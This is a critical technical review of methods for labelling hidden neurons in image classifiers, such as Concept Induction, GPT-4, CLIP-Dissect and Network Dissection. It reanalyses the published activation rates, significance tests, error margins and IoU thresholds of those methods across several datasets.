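GPT-4 successfully labelled the most neurons at every threshold, and CLIP-Dissect the fewest. Dalal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Concept Induction did best, mainly because it produced more distinct labels, and they argue that repeated labels add no new insight. This is reasonable if the aim is a varied vocabulary for describing the layer. But someone who wants to know what a particular neuron responds to would care more about the number of neurons with a confirmed label, where GPT-4 leads Concept Induction by 27 to 20.

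The paper reports that 19 different labels from Concept Induction, 5 from CLIP-Dissect and 12 from GPT-4 also passed the Mann–Whitney test, but two of these counts need correcting. Concept Induction's should be 18, because "building" failed the test. GPT-4's should be 14, because both labels that failed, "Living Room" for neuron 14 and "Urban Street Scene" for neuron 31, passed for other neurons. The failure for neuron 31 may be due to a misprint, because its z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.0164, whereas the printed value is 0.164.

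Most of GPT-4's confirmed labels name a type of scene, such as "Bathroom", "Kitchen" or "Street Scene". The network learned to sort photographs into ten scene classes, including these three, so its last hidden layer unsurprisingly responds to them. Concept Induction could use only object names, and the background knowledge did not link images to their scene classes. Concept Induction's labels are therefore more specific, but they may name an object that merely tends to appear in the scene the neuron responds to.

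If "confirmed" meant only that the neuron was on at all, the comparison shows which method finds words whose pictures produce some response, but not which method best describes the strong responses. A broad label could do well at a low threshold and badly at a high one, and the group did not publish target rates for higher thresholds.

The mean activations offer a rough check, since they do not depend on any threshold. Sixteen neurons have a confirmed label from both Concept Induction and GPT-4. Pictures of Concept Induction's label had the higher mean for seven of these neurons, and pictures of GPT-4's label for nine, so neither method is clearly better at naming what strongly excites a neuron. Some gaps are large in each direction. For neuron 43, "central_reservation" pictures averaged 7.43 and "Outdoor Urban Scene" pictures 4.10. For neuron 3, "night_table" pictures averaged 2.52 and "Bedroom"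 pictures 4.70.

Four neurons (3, 18, 43 and 49) received a confirmed label from all three methods. For neuron 49, the labels were "footboard, chain", "bedroom" and "Bedroom", which agree about the kind of room. Neuron 18 has three confirmed labels that do not agree:

| Method | Label for neuron 18 | Target rate | Non-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | slope | 92.1 per cent | 69.9 per cent |
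| CLIP-Dissect | dining | 93.5 per cent | 74.4 per cent |
| GPT-4 | Outdoor Scenery | 92.1 per cent | 73.9 per cent |

All three labels also passed the Mann–Whitney test. Neuron 18 may respond to something that dining rooms and hillsides share, such as a colour or texture, or it may respond to most pictures. Confirmation cannot tell us which. A reader who saw only one of the three labels would have no reason to doubt it.

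Results for labels near the 80 per cent threshold were also unstable. CLIP-Dissect's "bathroom" was confirmed for neuron 33 at 80.7 per cent, but only 71.1 per cent of the held-out pictures activated the neuron. GPT-4's "Living Room" for neuron 14 fell from 82.3 to 78.0 per cent. Both labels stayed on the list because the group did not apply the 80 per cent rule again.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

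Confirmation does not detect a high non-target rate or a label that covers only part of what the neuron responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues use two tests. The missing-labels test, described in the first section, deletes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test marks additional, randomly chosen images as showing the concept, which makes it too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both tests.

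A made-up example shows how the target rate behaves. Suppose a neuron is on for 100 of 1,000 pictures, exactly those that show a street. One altered label covers only half of the street pictures. The other covers all of them, plus 100 pictures that leave the neuron off.

| Label | Pictures with the label | Target rate | Non-target rate | IoU, counting whole pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 100 per cent | 0 per cent | 1.00 |
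| Too narrow | 50 | 100 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 0.50 |
| Too broad | 200 | 50 per cent | 0 per cent | 0.50 |

The target rate falls for the label that is too broad but stays perfect for the one that is too narrow. The non-target rate rises for the narrow label, but only to 5.3 per cent, because the 50 street pictures that lost their label are mixed in with 900 pictures that don't activate the neuron. IoU falls by half in both cases because it counts both kinds of mistake.

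Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" for the rate that fails to detect a label that is too narrow, while Dalal and colleagues call the same rate "recall". A reader who matched the results by name would therefore conclude that confirmation catches narrow labels and misses broad ones, when the reverse is true.

Neuron 1 may be a real case of a narrow label. "Cross_walk" has almost the same target and non-target rates as GPT-4's broader "Street Scene". The non-target pictures that Dalal and colleagues show activating the neuron came from searches such as "central_reservation", "road, car" and "fire_hydrant". These results fit a neuron that responds to streets in general, but they also fit one that responds to crosswalks, if many of the road pictures happen to contain one. Telling these apart requires pictures with every crosswalk marked, including pictures found under other search terms.

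## False activations at four thresholds on two image collections

A label can pass the 80 per cent rule even if the neuron also activates for many pictures that do not show the concept. In their 2024 error-margin paper, Dalal and colleagues measured the rate of these false activations, using the same network and the three best Concept Induction labels for each neuron. They set four thresholds: any activation above zero, and activations above 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the neuron's maximum. They tested Google pictures first and then ADE20K photographs. They reported only labels with a target activation rate above 80 per cent at the lowest threshold, which left 37 pairings of a label with a single neuron and 15 of a label with a group of neurons.

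### Raising the threshold on the Google pictures

The table gives four of the single neurons, with all rates in per cent.

| Neuron and label | Target rate, above 0 | Non-target rate, above 0 | Above 20 per cent | Above 40 per cent | Above 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, building | 89.0 | 72.3 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| 1, cross_walk | 88.8 | 28.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 43, central_reservation | 95.5 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
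| 62, buffet | 83.6 | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

Neuron 0 activates for nearly three in four non-building pictures at the lowest threshold and about one in 44 at the highest. At 60 per cent of the maximum, all 37 single-neuron pairings have a non-target rate below 5 per cent.

A stricter threshold also counts the neuron as inactive for some pictures that do show the concept, and the published tables do not show how many. Dalal and colleagues describe calculating target rates at each threshold but print only those for activations above zero. Their 2026 article reprints the table, again with target rates only for that threshold.

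The activations published for the held-out pictures show roughly how many correct activations a higher threshold loses. For neuron 1, 40 per cent of the maximum is 4.36, which is above the median activation of the 47 held-out crosswalk pictures. At most 23 of them exceeded it, while 43 exceeded zero. Raising the threshold to 40 per cent cuts the false activations from 28.2 to 1.5 per cent, but it also loses at least 20 of the 43 crosswalk pictures that had activated the neuron.

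The previous section's argument from medians gives a lower limit on the maximum for other neurons. It implies that neurons 0, 18 and 49 are also off for at least half of their target pictures at 40 per cent of the maximum, and neurons 19, 29, 36 and 48 at 60 per cent. Including neuron 1's, eight of the 20 confirmed labels would fail the 80 per cent rule at the thresholds where their false activations become rare.

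### Requiring several neurons at once

Several neurons often receive related labels, and Dalal and colleagues suggest reading such neurons together. A group is active only when all its neurons are active. Because 64 neurons can form 2^64 groups, they tested only groups of neurons with related labels. The concept "skyscraper" has the most groups.

| Neurons | Target rate, above 0 | Non-target rate, above 0 | Non-target rate, above 20 per cent |
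|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4 | 54.9 | 21.9 |
| 54 | 98.7 | 70.4 | 26.9 |
| 63 | 94.4 | 51.6 | 20.6 |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2 | 47.4 | 7.9 |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4 | 29.1 | 3.0 |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6 | 13.1 | 0.9 |

The group of three neurons activates for 29.1 per cent of the non-target pictures, compared with 51.6 per cent for the best single neuron, and still activates for about 95 per cent of the skyscraper pictures. Adding neuron 26 cuts false activations by more than half but lowers the target rate by 15 percentage points.

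Single neurons and groups cannot be compared exactly, because they were not measured on the same target pictures. A group of three cannot be on more often than any one of its members, yet the table lists the group at 95.4 per cent and neuron 63, one of its members, at 94.4. The group rates are all consistent with a pool of 917 pictures, while the rates for neurons 22 and 54 are consistent with a pool of 156.

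Neurons in a group also activate falsely on some of the same pictures. If neurons 22, 54 and 63 activated independently on non-target pictures, all three would be on together for about 20 per cent of them (0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516), but the measured figure is 29.1 per cent. With a threshold of 20 per cent of the maximum, independence would give 1.2 per cent, and the measured figure is 3.0 per cent. Grouping therefore reduces false activations, but by less than the single-neuron rates would suggest.

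Groups are also available only where several neurons share a concept. Of the 33 labels that Dalal and colleagues carried over to the second image collection, five belong to groups ("building", "pillow", "road", "route" and "skyscraper"). The other 28, including "cross_walk", each belong to a single neuron.

### The same labels on ADE20K

Unlike the Google pictures, ADE20K images come with object annotations. Dalal and colleagues found these too incomplete, so they paid crowd workers to fill the gaps in 1,050 randomly chosen images. Five workers viewed each batch of 30 images and ticked every concept that applied from a list of 33. Dalal and colleagues do not report how many of the five had to agree.

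Dalal and colleagues predicted that the non-target rates on ADE20K would be similar to or lower than the Google rates. Each cell below gives the Google rate, then the ADE20K rate, in per cent.

| Label (neurons) | Above 0 | Above 20 per cent | Above 40 per cent | Above 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| building (0, 63) | 43.4 / 11.5 | 12.3 / 5.2 | 2.3 / 1.5 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| road (48, 51) | 44.6 / 8.5 | 17.7 / 7.0 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 0.7 / 0.9 |
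| central_reservation (43) | 85.0 / 44.9 | 58.0 / 34.3 | 19.7 / 14.9 | 2.9 / 3.8 |
| cross_walk (1) | 28.2 / 21.5 | 6.8 / 16.4 | 1.5 / 9.8 | 0.5 / 2.9 |
| buffet (62) | 32.7 / 40.1 | 12.4 / 25.8 | 3.7 / 9.5 | 0.8 / 1.8 |

The prediction mostly holds at the lowest threshold, where 28 of the 33 labels have a lower false activation rate on ADE20K. The number of labels with a higher rate on ADE20K is 5 above zero, 5 above 20 per cent, 15 above 40 per cent and 18 above 60 per cent. The prediction therefore fails for more than half of the labels at the strictest threshold, where a neuron looks most like a detector. "Buffet" and "open_fireplace, coffee_table" have a higher rate on ADE20K at all four thresholds.

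Part of the fall for "building" and "road" probably comes from the annotation, since an image with an unlabelled building stops counting as a false activation once a worker marks the building. The workers seem to have marked generously. Each printed rate is a whole number of images divided by the size of the non-target set, so that size can be worked out from the rates. "Skyscraper" has 864 non-target images and "edifice, skyscraper" has 769, so about 186 images were marked with the first label and 281 with the second. A label that requires both an edifice and a skyscraper should not apply to more images than "skyscraper" alone, so some workers must have read "and" as "or", or ticked the boxes inconsistently.

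The rise for "cross_walk" helps with the previous section's open question of whether neuron 1 responds to crosswalks or to streets in general. The rates are consistent with 77 of 787 images without a marked crosswalk activating neuron 1 above 40 per cent of its maximum. That is unlikely for a neuron that detects crosswalks, unless the workers missed many of them, and they did mark about 263 images as having one. A neuron that responds to street scenes would produce this pattern, because ADE20K contains many streets, while the Google pictures for the other labels are largely of taps, pillows and mountains.

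Something similar may explain "buffet". The word can mean a spread of food or a sideboard. GPT-4 labelled neuron 62 "Dining Room", and 95 per cent of the dining room pictures activated it. If the neuron responds to dining rooms, a collection with many dining rooms will produce many false activations for "buffet".

In a later version of the error-margin paper, Dalal and colleagues accept that neuron 62 behaved somewhat differently on ADE20K. They argue that such differences strengthen their findings, because the results were statistically significant despite them. But "buffet" did not reach significance at any of the four thresholds.

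### The statistical tests

Dalal and colleagues tested the prediction in two steps. They first ran a Mann–Whitney test for each label at each threshold, 132 in all, with the hypothesis that the non-target rate is higher for Google pictures than for ADE20K. They called a label confirmed if p was below 0.05, which is a different use of "confirmed" from the 80 per cent rule. Then, at each threshold, they ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the confirmed labels only. This test takes the pairs of rates for several labels together and checks whether the differences tend to go in the same direction.

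| Threshold | Labels that passed the first test, of 33 | Of those, higher on ADE20K | All labels higher on ADE20K | p in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| Above 20 per cent | 15 | 2 | 5 | 0.0004 |
| Above 40 per cent | 21 | 8 | 15 | 0.048 |
| Above 60 per cent | 23 | 11 | 18 | 0.058 |

Of the 72 passes, 21 are for labels whose rate is higher on ADE20K, the opposite of the hypothesis, so the rise in passes with the threshold is weaker support than it looks. The clearest case is the four-neuron "skyscraper" group above 60 per cent of the maximum. No Google picture activated it, one ADE20K image in 864 did, and the printed p-value is 6 × 10⁻²⁶. Comparing those two rates could not give a p-value that small, let alone one supporting a higher rate on Google.

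The first test also misses large differences in the predicted direction. The rate for "road" falls from 44.6 to 8.5 per cent at the lowest threshold and does not pass, while "tap, crapper" falls from 70.6 to 62.2 per cent and passes with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁸. The test therefore can't have been run on the rates themselves. It may have used the activation values, but the paper does not specify.

The second test looks for a general tendency, so it should include the labels that go against that tendency, but the first step had already removed most of them. At the zero threshold, the five labels that did worse on ADE20K all dropped out. The remaining 13 all went the same way, so the p-value had to be the smallest that 13 pairs can give (1/2¹³, or about 0.0001). Even after this selection, the result at the 60 per cent threshold is not significant. Its p-value is 0.058 in the full table in the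 appendix, although the main text gives it as below 0.05.

The 33 labels are also not independent, because they come from only 24 neurons, and neuron 29 supplies three of them. The plain counts are a better guide than the p-values. By those counts, false activations clearly fall on ADE20K at the two lower thresholds but change in no consistent direction at the two higher ones.

### Reading a non-target rate as an error rate

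Dalal and colleagues call the non-target rate the label's "error margin". For "buffet", with a threshold of 20 per cent of the maximum, the margin is 12.374 per cent. They conclude that if a new image activates neuron 62 above this threshold, the network has detected a buffet, and that the detection is "wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases". In the 2026 article, they repeat this sentence and also claim high precision for their labels.

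But the share of detections that are wrong is a different figure from the non-target rate. It also depends on the target rate and, as the neuron 1 example in the first section showed, on how common the concept is:

share of detections that are wrong = F × (1 − b) / (F × (1 − b) + T × b)

Here F is the non-target rate, T is the target rate and b is the share of all images that show the concept. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet and 80 of these activate the neuron. Of the other 9,900 images, 12.374 per cent, or about 1,225, also activate it. The neuron is then active for about 1,305 images, 94 per cent of which do not show a buffet.

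Setting T, the target rate for "buffet", at 80 per cent is generous. The actual rate above 20 per cent of the maximum activation is not published, but it cannot exceed the 83.6 per cent measured above zero. The next table keeps T at 80 per cent and varies only how many of 10,000 images show buffets.

| Images with a buffet | Of these, neuron on | Other images, neuron on | Detections that are wrong |
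|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 1,225 | 94 per cent |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,114 | 58 per cent |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 619 | 13 per cent |

The claimed limit of 12.4 per cent is correct only if more than half of the images show a buffet. Even if the neuron activated on every buffet image, at least 47 per cent of the images would have to show one.

A stricter threshold reduces false activations, but many detections are still wrong when the concept is rare. With the threshold at 60 per cent of the maximum activation, 0.825 per cent of the non-target Google pictures activate the neuron. At that rate, among 10,000 images that include 100 buffets, the neuron would activate for about 82 other images and at most 84 of the buffets, so about half of its detections would be wrong.

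The ADE20K results allow a check that doesn't require assuming how many images show a buffet. The rates for "buffet" are consistent with 887 non-target images, which leaves 163 marked as showing one. For "cross_walk", 263 images are marked. The last column below gives the lowest possible share of wrong detections, which assumes that the neuron activated on every marked image. All figures are percentages.

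| Label and threshold | Claimed error margin | Non-target rate on ADE20K | Wrong detections on ADE20K, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| buffet, above 0 | 32.7 | 40.1 | 69 |
| buffet, above 20 per cent | 12.4 | 25.8 | 58 |
| buffet, above 40 per cent | 3.7 | 9.5 | 34 |
| buffet, above 60 per cent | 0.8 | 1.8 | 9 |
| cross_walk, above 0 | 28.2 | 21.5 | 39 |
| cross_walk, above 20 per cent | 6.8 | 16.4 | 33 |
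| cross_walk, above 40 per cent | 1.5 | 9.8 | 23 |
| cross_walk, above 60 per cent | 0.5 | 2.9 | 8 |

The margin fails in both senses for the paper's own example. The non-target rate on the second collection is twice the supposed maximum, and at least 58 per cent of the detections are wrong. The true shares of wrong detections are probably higher, since neither neuron is likely to be on for every marked image. Dalal and colleagues could calculate these shares by counting how many of the annotated images that activate each neuron show its concept.

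## Repeating the labelling with other categories and image collections

In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) trained five new networks and labelled the neurons of each with Concept Induction. The group's earlier published results for images all came from networks that sort ADE20K photographs into the same ten kinds of scene.

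The repeat experiments kept the ResNet50V2 architecture, the dense layer of 64 neurons, the 80/20 rule, ECII and the 80 per cent confirmation rule, but varied the scene categories across five networks. The first network learned the original ten categories again. The second learned ten new ones, made up of snowy mountains and nine indoor scenes such as attics, offices and hotel rooms. The third learned ten more, including beaches, castles and closets. The fourth learned all 30, and the fifth learned those 30 plus 20 others, such as lighthouses, cockpits and shoe shops.

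The group also changed some details of the procedure. They set aside 20 per cent of each image set for probing, or about 1,240 images for the original ten categories, compared with 1,370 in the earlier study. They downloaded 100 Google pictures per label instead of up to 200, and used 80 for the confirmation step and 20 for the Mann–Whitney test.

| Categories | Images | Validation accuracy (per cent) | Confirmed labels | Confirmed and significant | Different labels among the significant ones |
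|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten, 2024 study | 7,557 | 86.46 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Original ten, retrained | 6,187 | 87.50 | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| Ten new, nine indoor | 983 | 75.00 | 23 | 17 | 8 |
| Ten new, mixed | 676 | 89.06 | in online appendix | 15 | in online appendix |
| All 30 | 7,846 | 79.05 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 30 plus 20 more | 8,741 | 76.88 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Akkamahadevi and colleagues compare their results with the original study by counting significant labels. Their experiments produced 15, 17, 15, 19 and 7, against 19 in the original, and they conclude that this broadly confirms the original findings. The published activation figures again suggest that any activation above zero counted as "on", so the earlier doubt about what a confirmed label means applies here too.

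The retrained ten-category network has almost as many confirmed labels as the original, but four of them failed the significance test, compared with one in 2024. The smaller test sample probably isn't the reason, because in all four cases the target pictures activated the neuron barely more than the other pictures did, or less. Neuron 46, labelled "Air conditioning and Desk lamp", was active for all 20 target pictures but also for 89 per cent of the others.

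### What the number of categories changed

The number of significant labels showed no steady trend as the number of categories increased. It did not fall between 10 and 30 categories, but fell from 19 to 7 between 30 and 50.

Akkamahadevi and colleagues suggest that the drop occurred because the task is harder, the categories overlap more, and the 20 added categories have few images. They also suggest that a neuron in the larger network may respond to several categories at once, so that no single label reaches 80 per cent. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test any of them.

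The 20 added categories have only 895 images, or about 45 each, of which roughly 36 were used for training. The original ten have more than 600 each. To isolate the effect of the number of categories, the group would have needed the same number of images per category for every network and several training runs per setting, but they report only one.

The five rows other than the one for 50 categories average 17 significant labels out of 64 neurons. If each neuron independently had that chance of getting a significant label, the count would typically vary by roughly three or four between runs. The counts of 15 to 19 in those five rows fit that, but the count of 7 at 50 categories is 10 below the average, nearly three times the typical variation. Neurons in one network are not independent, so the real variation could be larger, but the drop at 50 categories is probably more than noise.

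Some of the failures may come from the image search rather than the neurons. In the 50-category network, ECII labelled neuron 44 "Rock and Mortal" with a perfect coverage of 1.000, but only 5 per cent of the images found under that label activated the neuron. It is unclear what images a search for "Mortal" returns.

The authors also argue that the few labels that passed in the 50-category network belong to highly specific neurons, because seven of the eight confirmed labels were significant. The non-target rates do not support this. These seven neurons were on for an average of 54 per cent of the held-out pictures found under other labels, compared with 57 per cent for the 30-category network.

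The mostly indoor set's count of 17, by contrast, makes its result look better than it is. Ten of those neurons are labelled "Mountain". Snowy mountains were the only outdoor category in that set, so the ten neurons may just separate outdoor scenes from indoor ones. The label would pass the test on Google pictures whether the neurons detect mountains or outdoor scenes in general. When Dalal and colleagues compared Concept Induction with GPT-4, they gave little credit to repeated labels. By that standard, this network yielded eight labels, about as many as the 50-category network.

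### SUN2012 and a different architecture

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* applies the method to SUN2012, another large collection of annotated scene photographs. The researchers used its ten largest categories, which match the original ten from ADE20K except that snowy mountains replace conference rooms. They used 3,157 images for training and validation and 793 for probing, and again downloaded up to 100 pictures per label from Google.

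They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the Mann–Whitney test. They compare the 32 with 19 on ADE20K and conclude that the method transfers. But 19 is the number of ADE20K neurons that passed both steps, so the matching comparison is 32 with the 20 confirmed on ADE20K, or 29 with 19. The ADE20K network also had fewer active neurons to label.

| | ADE20K, ResNet50V2 | SUN2012, InceptionV3 |
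|---|---|---|
| Neurons that activated at all | 50 | 64 |
| Confirmed labels | 20 | 32 |
| Confirmed, as a share of neurons that activated | 40 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Confirmed and significant | 19 | 29 |
| Different labels among the significant ones | 18 | 23 |
| Average non-target rate of confirmed labels | 56 per cent | 53 per cent |

SUN2012's advantage is 13 neurons, but only five if we count different labels. Six of its 29 significant neurons share the label "snowy_mountain" and a seventh has "snow, mountain". As in the mostly indoor set above, one distinctive outdoor category accounts for a good part of the count.

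Even the smaller difference has no clear cause. The SUN2012 network has a different architecture, InceptionV3, which the researchers chose because it classified best (92.71 per cent on validation images). The image collection, one category, the annotation vocabulary and the number of probing images also changed. The researchers had already fine-tuned a ResNet50V2 on the same SUN2012 images, so labelling its neurons would have shown how much the architecture mattered. Labelling the InceptionV3 that Dalal and colleagues trained on ADE20K would be less informative, because its accuracy was only 51.43 per cent.

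Several of the 32 labels are close to the 80 per cent threshold, and four have a target rate of exactly 80.00 per cent, which the rule accepts. In the 30-category network, "Slope and Truck" also scored exactly 80 per cent, but Akkamahadevi and colleagues did not include it among their 19. On the 20 held-out pictures per label, five of the 32 neurons fell below 80 per cent, with "bedroom, duvet" lowest at 65. Each picture changes the rate by five percentage points, so some of this is chance.

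*Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the fuller account of the experiment by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, also covers a network that classifies news articles. For that network they applied the 80 per cent rule again, on held-out sentences, and dropped six of 31 labels before testing for significance. Applying the rule again in the same way would reduce the SUN2012 result from 29 neurons to 25.

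That account also lists the 32 neurons whose labels failed. Eleven of them activated less often for pictures of their own label than for other pictures. Neuron 34's label, "little_bear, cabinet_dresser", had a coverage of 0.96, yet none of its target pictures activated the neuron, while 55 per cent of the other pictures did. Ten of these eleven labels had a coverage of at least 0.96. As on ADE20K, high coverage on the probing images did little to guarantee that a label would work on new ones.

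### Crop images, with texture measurements as labels

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* changes much more. The researchers studied what networks pick up from the backgrounds of photographs of crops, weeds and flowers. They cut five patches of 20 by 20 pixels from every image, enlarged them and ran them through trained networks, covering five image collections, four architectures and three depths per architecture.

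The labels describe measured image properties rather than objects. For each patch, a program measures properties such as edge strength and texture, and the researchers divide each measurement into intervals. To match a label, a patch must fall into certain intervals, for example between 0.105 and 0.150 on one texture measure. A computer can check this exactly, which removes two weaknesses of the earlier studies, the image search and the incomplete annotations.

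The researchers chose each label on 70 per cent of the images and tested it on the other 30. They did not use the 80 per cent confirmation rule. They called a pairing of a neuron with a family of measurements validated if it met two conditions on the held-out images:

- The neuron activated more strongly for patches that satisfy the label than for the rest, with p below 0.05 in a Mann–Whitney test.
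- Cliff's delta was at least 0.33 in size. This is the chance that a random patch with the label activates the neuron more than a random patch without it, minus the chance of the reverse.

A delta of 0.33 means that a patch with the label activates the neuron more strongly than a patch without it about two times in three. This requirement is stricter than the earlier test on Google pictures, which some labels passed with a smaller difference.

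The researchers started from 105,000 combinations, but 48,013 pairs reached the test, because the search often returned no usable label or too few held-out patches satisfied it. Of those pairs, 13,164 were validated, which is 27.4 per cent of the pairs tested and 12.5 per cent of all combinations.

The researchers describe no correction for the number of tests. If none of the labels were related to their neurons, about 5 per cent of the tests, or 2,400, would still reach p < 0.05. The validated total is more than five times that, so chance could explain a noticeable share of it, but not most. The requirement for delta offers less protection than it seems to, because they accepted groups as small as three patches. When roughly eight or fewer patches satisfy a label, any difference large enough to reach p < 0.05 also has a delta above 0.33.

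They did not vary the 80/20 cut either, so the 13,164 pairs show nothing about whether another cut would have produced the same labels.

#### Depth and image collection

The average validation rate was 40.2 per cent in the middle layers, 26.9 per cent in the layers after them and 12.0 per cent in the deepest. Part of this gap arises because the researchers used a language model to choose which measurements to test at each layer, and so tested edge and Gabor measurements (a type of texture filter) only in the middle layers. These two had the highest validation rates, 64.5 and 60.9 per cent.

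The decline remains for measurements they tested at all three depths. The figure for Tamura texture, which describes properties such as coarseness, fell from 55.2 to 46.6 to 33.6 per cent. This is probably because deeper layers respond less to texture and more to whole objects, which these labels cannot describe. When Bau and colleagues used object and scene words as well as textures, human judges accepted more labels in the last convolutional layer than in the first. The best depth for labelling therefore seems to depend on the vocabulary.

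Differences between the collections also depend on the criteria. Sugarcane had the highest validation rate (40.5 per cent) and cassava the lowest (19.2 per cent).

| Collection | Approximate number of images | Pairs tested | Significant (per cent of tested) | Validated (per cent of tested) | Validated (per cent of significant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava | 21,400 | 11,251 | 54 | 19 | 36 |
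| OpenSprayer | 10,000 | 9,989 | 39 | 22 | 56 |
| Oxford flowers | 8,200 | 11,115 | 47 | 28 | 59 |
| Sugarcane | 3,000 | 10,006 | 55 | 41 | 74 |
| WeedCrop | 2,800 | 5,652 | 29 | 29 | 99.9 |

Cassava and sugarcane have almost the same results when labels only have to be statistically significant. They differ clearly only when the labels must also show a large difference in activation. The last column rises steadily as the collections get smaller. This is expected, because even a weak difference is significant with thousands of test images. In WeedCrop, the smallest collection, the minimum delta removed one of 1,642 pairs.

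### A method that repeats and a label that persists

The three studies show that Concept Induction can produce labels that pass its tests for newly trained networks, new categories and new image collections. But training a new network cannot show whether a given neuron keeps its label, because the new network has different neurons.

Akkamahadevi and colleagues compare neuron 22 in the original network, labelled "skyscraper", with neuron 22 in the retrained one, labelled "Bus and Autobus". They attribute the change to randomness in training and to the sensitivity of Concept Induction to small differences in activation. But the number 22 only gives a neuron's position in the layer. Swapping two neurons in a dense layer, together with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Because training starts from random weights, there is no reason to expect neuron 22 to have the same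 role in both networks.

Some of the original labels reappeared on other neurons in the retrained network. "Skyscraper" was the label of neurons 22 and 54 in the original network and of neurons 9 and 13 in the retrained one. "Night table" went from neuron 3 to neuron 25, and "mountain, bushes" from neuron 16 to neuron 44. The SUN2012 network also has a confirmed crosswalk neuron, number 47, with a target rate of 81 per cent and a non-target rate of 23 per cent, compared with 89 and 29 per cent for neuron 1 in the original. This suggests that networks trained on similar scenes develop some similar neurons.

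Matching neuron numbers are no better as evidence of stability. Neuron 54 is labelled "skyscraper" in both the original network and the 50-category network, with target rates of 98.7 and 98.75 per cent. This coincidence is unsurprising when a layer of 64 neurons has several skyscraper neurons.

A fair comparison between two networks would first pair up neurons that respond to the same images and then compare their labels. None of the three studies does this. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) makes a related comparison, but of concepts extracted from a layer's activations instead of single neurons. The researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained model on bird photographs twice, with different random seeds, and the concepts in the two versions had an average similarity of about 0.89. For two models with different pretraining, the average was about 0.80. Changing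 the seed therefore altered the learned concepts, but less than changing the pretraining did.

The more direct way to test whether a label persists is to keep the network and change one step of the labelling. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) does this in a small example with a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. The researchers used CLIP-Dissect to track how the labels of individual neurons developed during training, then replaced the Broden concepts with 20,000 common English words. The three neurons they highlight ended up at the same reference points as before. When they used Network Dissection as the labelling method instead, the label of neuron 373 changed from a texture word to "ampitheatre" (their spelling).

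## The activation and overlap cut-offs in Network Dissection

Network Dissection has two cut-offs. The activation threshold determines where in an image a neuron counts as active. The best-matching concept must then exceed a minimum IoU to become the neuron's label. Changing the minimum IoU can only add or remove labels, but changing the activation threshold can replace one label with another.

### How the method applies the cut-offs

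Bau and colleagues count a neuron as on for its top 0.5 per cent of activations and require an IoU above 0.04 to give it a concept label. They set the activation threshold on the coarse activation maps but apply it after enlarging them, so the share of pixels counted as on can differ somewhat from 0.5 per cent. They compute each concept's IoU only over images that have at least one label from the same category, such as images with a texture label when the concept is a texture.

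Network Dissection chooses a neuron's label and calculates its IoU on the same images, which can make the label look more accurate than it is. *Net2Vec* (2018) uses a related method that starts from a concept and looks for the neuron that matches it best. It keeps the 0.5 per cent threshold, but chooses the neuron on training images and reports its IoU on separate validation images. It also applies the threshold before enlarging the activation map.

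### What the minimum IoU decides

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 requires little overlap. If the on region and the concept are the same size, only 7.7 per cent of each must coincide. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as "surprisingly low" and lacking a stated justification. It also objects that even the best example neurons in the original paper reach an IoU of only 0.30.

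A low score can still be well above chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels would share about 0.5 per cent of their area by chance, so sharing 7.7 per cent is roughly 15 times the chance level.

Bau and colleagues describe their qualitative results as "insensitive to the IoU threshold". A different threshold changes how many neurons count as detectors but not the order of the networks, so ResNet still has more distinct detectors than AlexNet. But many single neurons score close to the threshold, so a small change in it would give many of them a label or take one away. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) reports a mean IoU of 0.059 for the best single concepts in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023)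 reports a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03 for the same kind of network.

La Rosa and colleagues also measured how well Network Dissection's labels fit individual images. On average, the on region touched the labelled concept in only 14 per cent of the images where the neuron was on. Some of the other images may show the concept elsewhere, but most detections would probably still be wrong. Of the images that show the concept, 58 per cent had some of it inside the on region. This measure is similar to a target activation rate, for which Dalal and colleagues require at least 80 per cent.

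*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies the same 0.04 minimum IoU to chest X-rays, where one of the two collections marks diseases with rectangular boxes instead of exact outlines. The researchers accept that the minimum affects the number of detectors and are interested only in comparing models. That limit is sensible, because a box usually takes in more than the diseased area and an IoU of 0.04 may mean something different there.

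### A minimum score for vision transformers

CLIP-Dissect does not use IoU, but its matching score can serve the same purpose. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label 768 neurons in each of the 12 blocks of four vision transformers, with 113,305 probing images and the usual list of 20,000 words. They needed a minimum score so that they could analyse only reliable labels.

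Oikarinen and Weng suggested a cut-off of 0.16 based on a user study. Dorszewski and colleagues instead used each layer's mean score, because scores depend on the probing images and the concept set. The mean was about 0.17 for three of the models and 0.21 for DINOv2.

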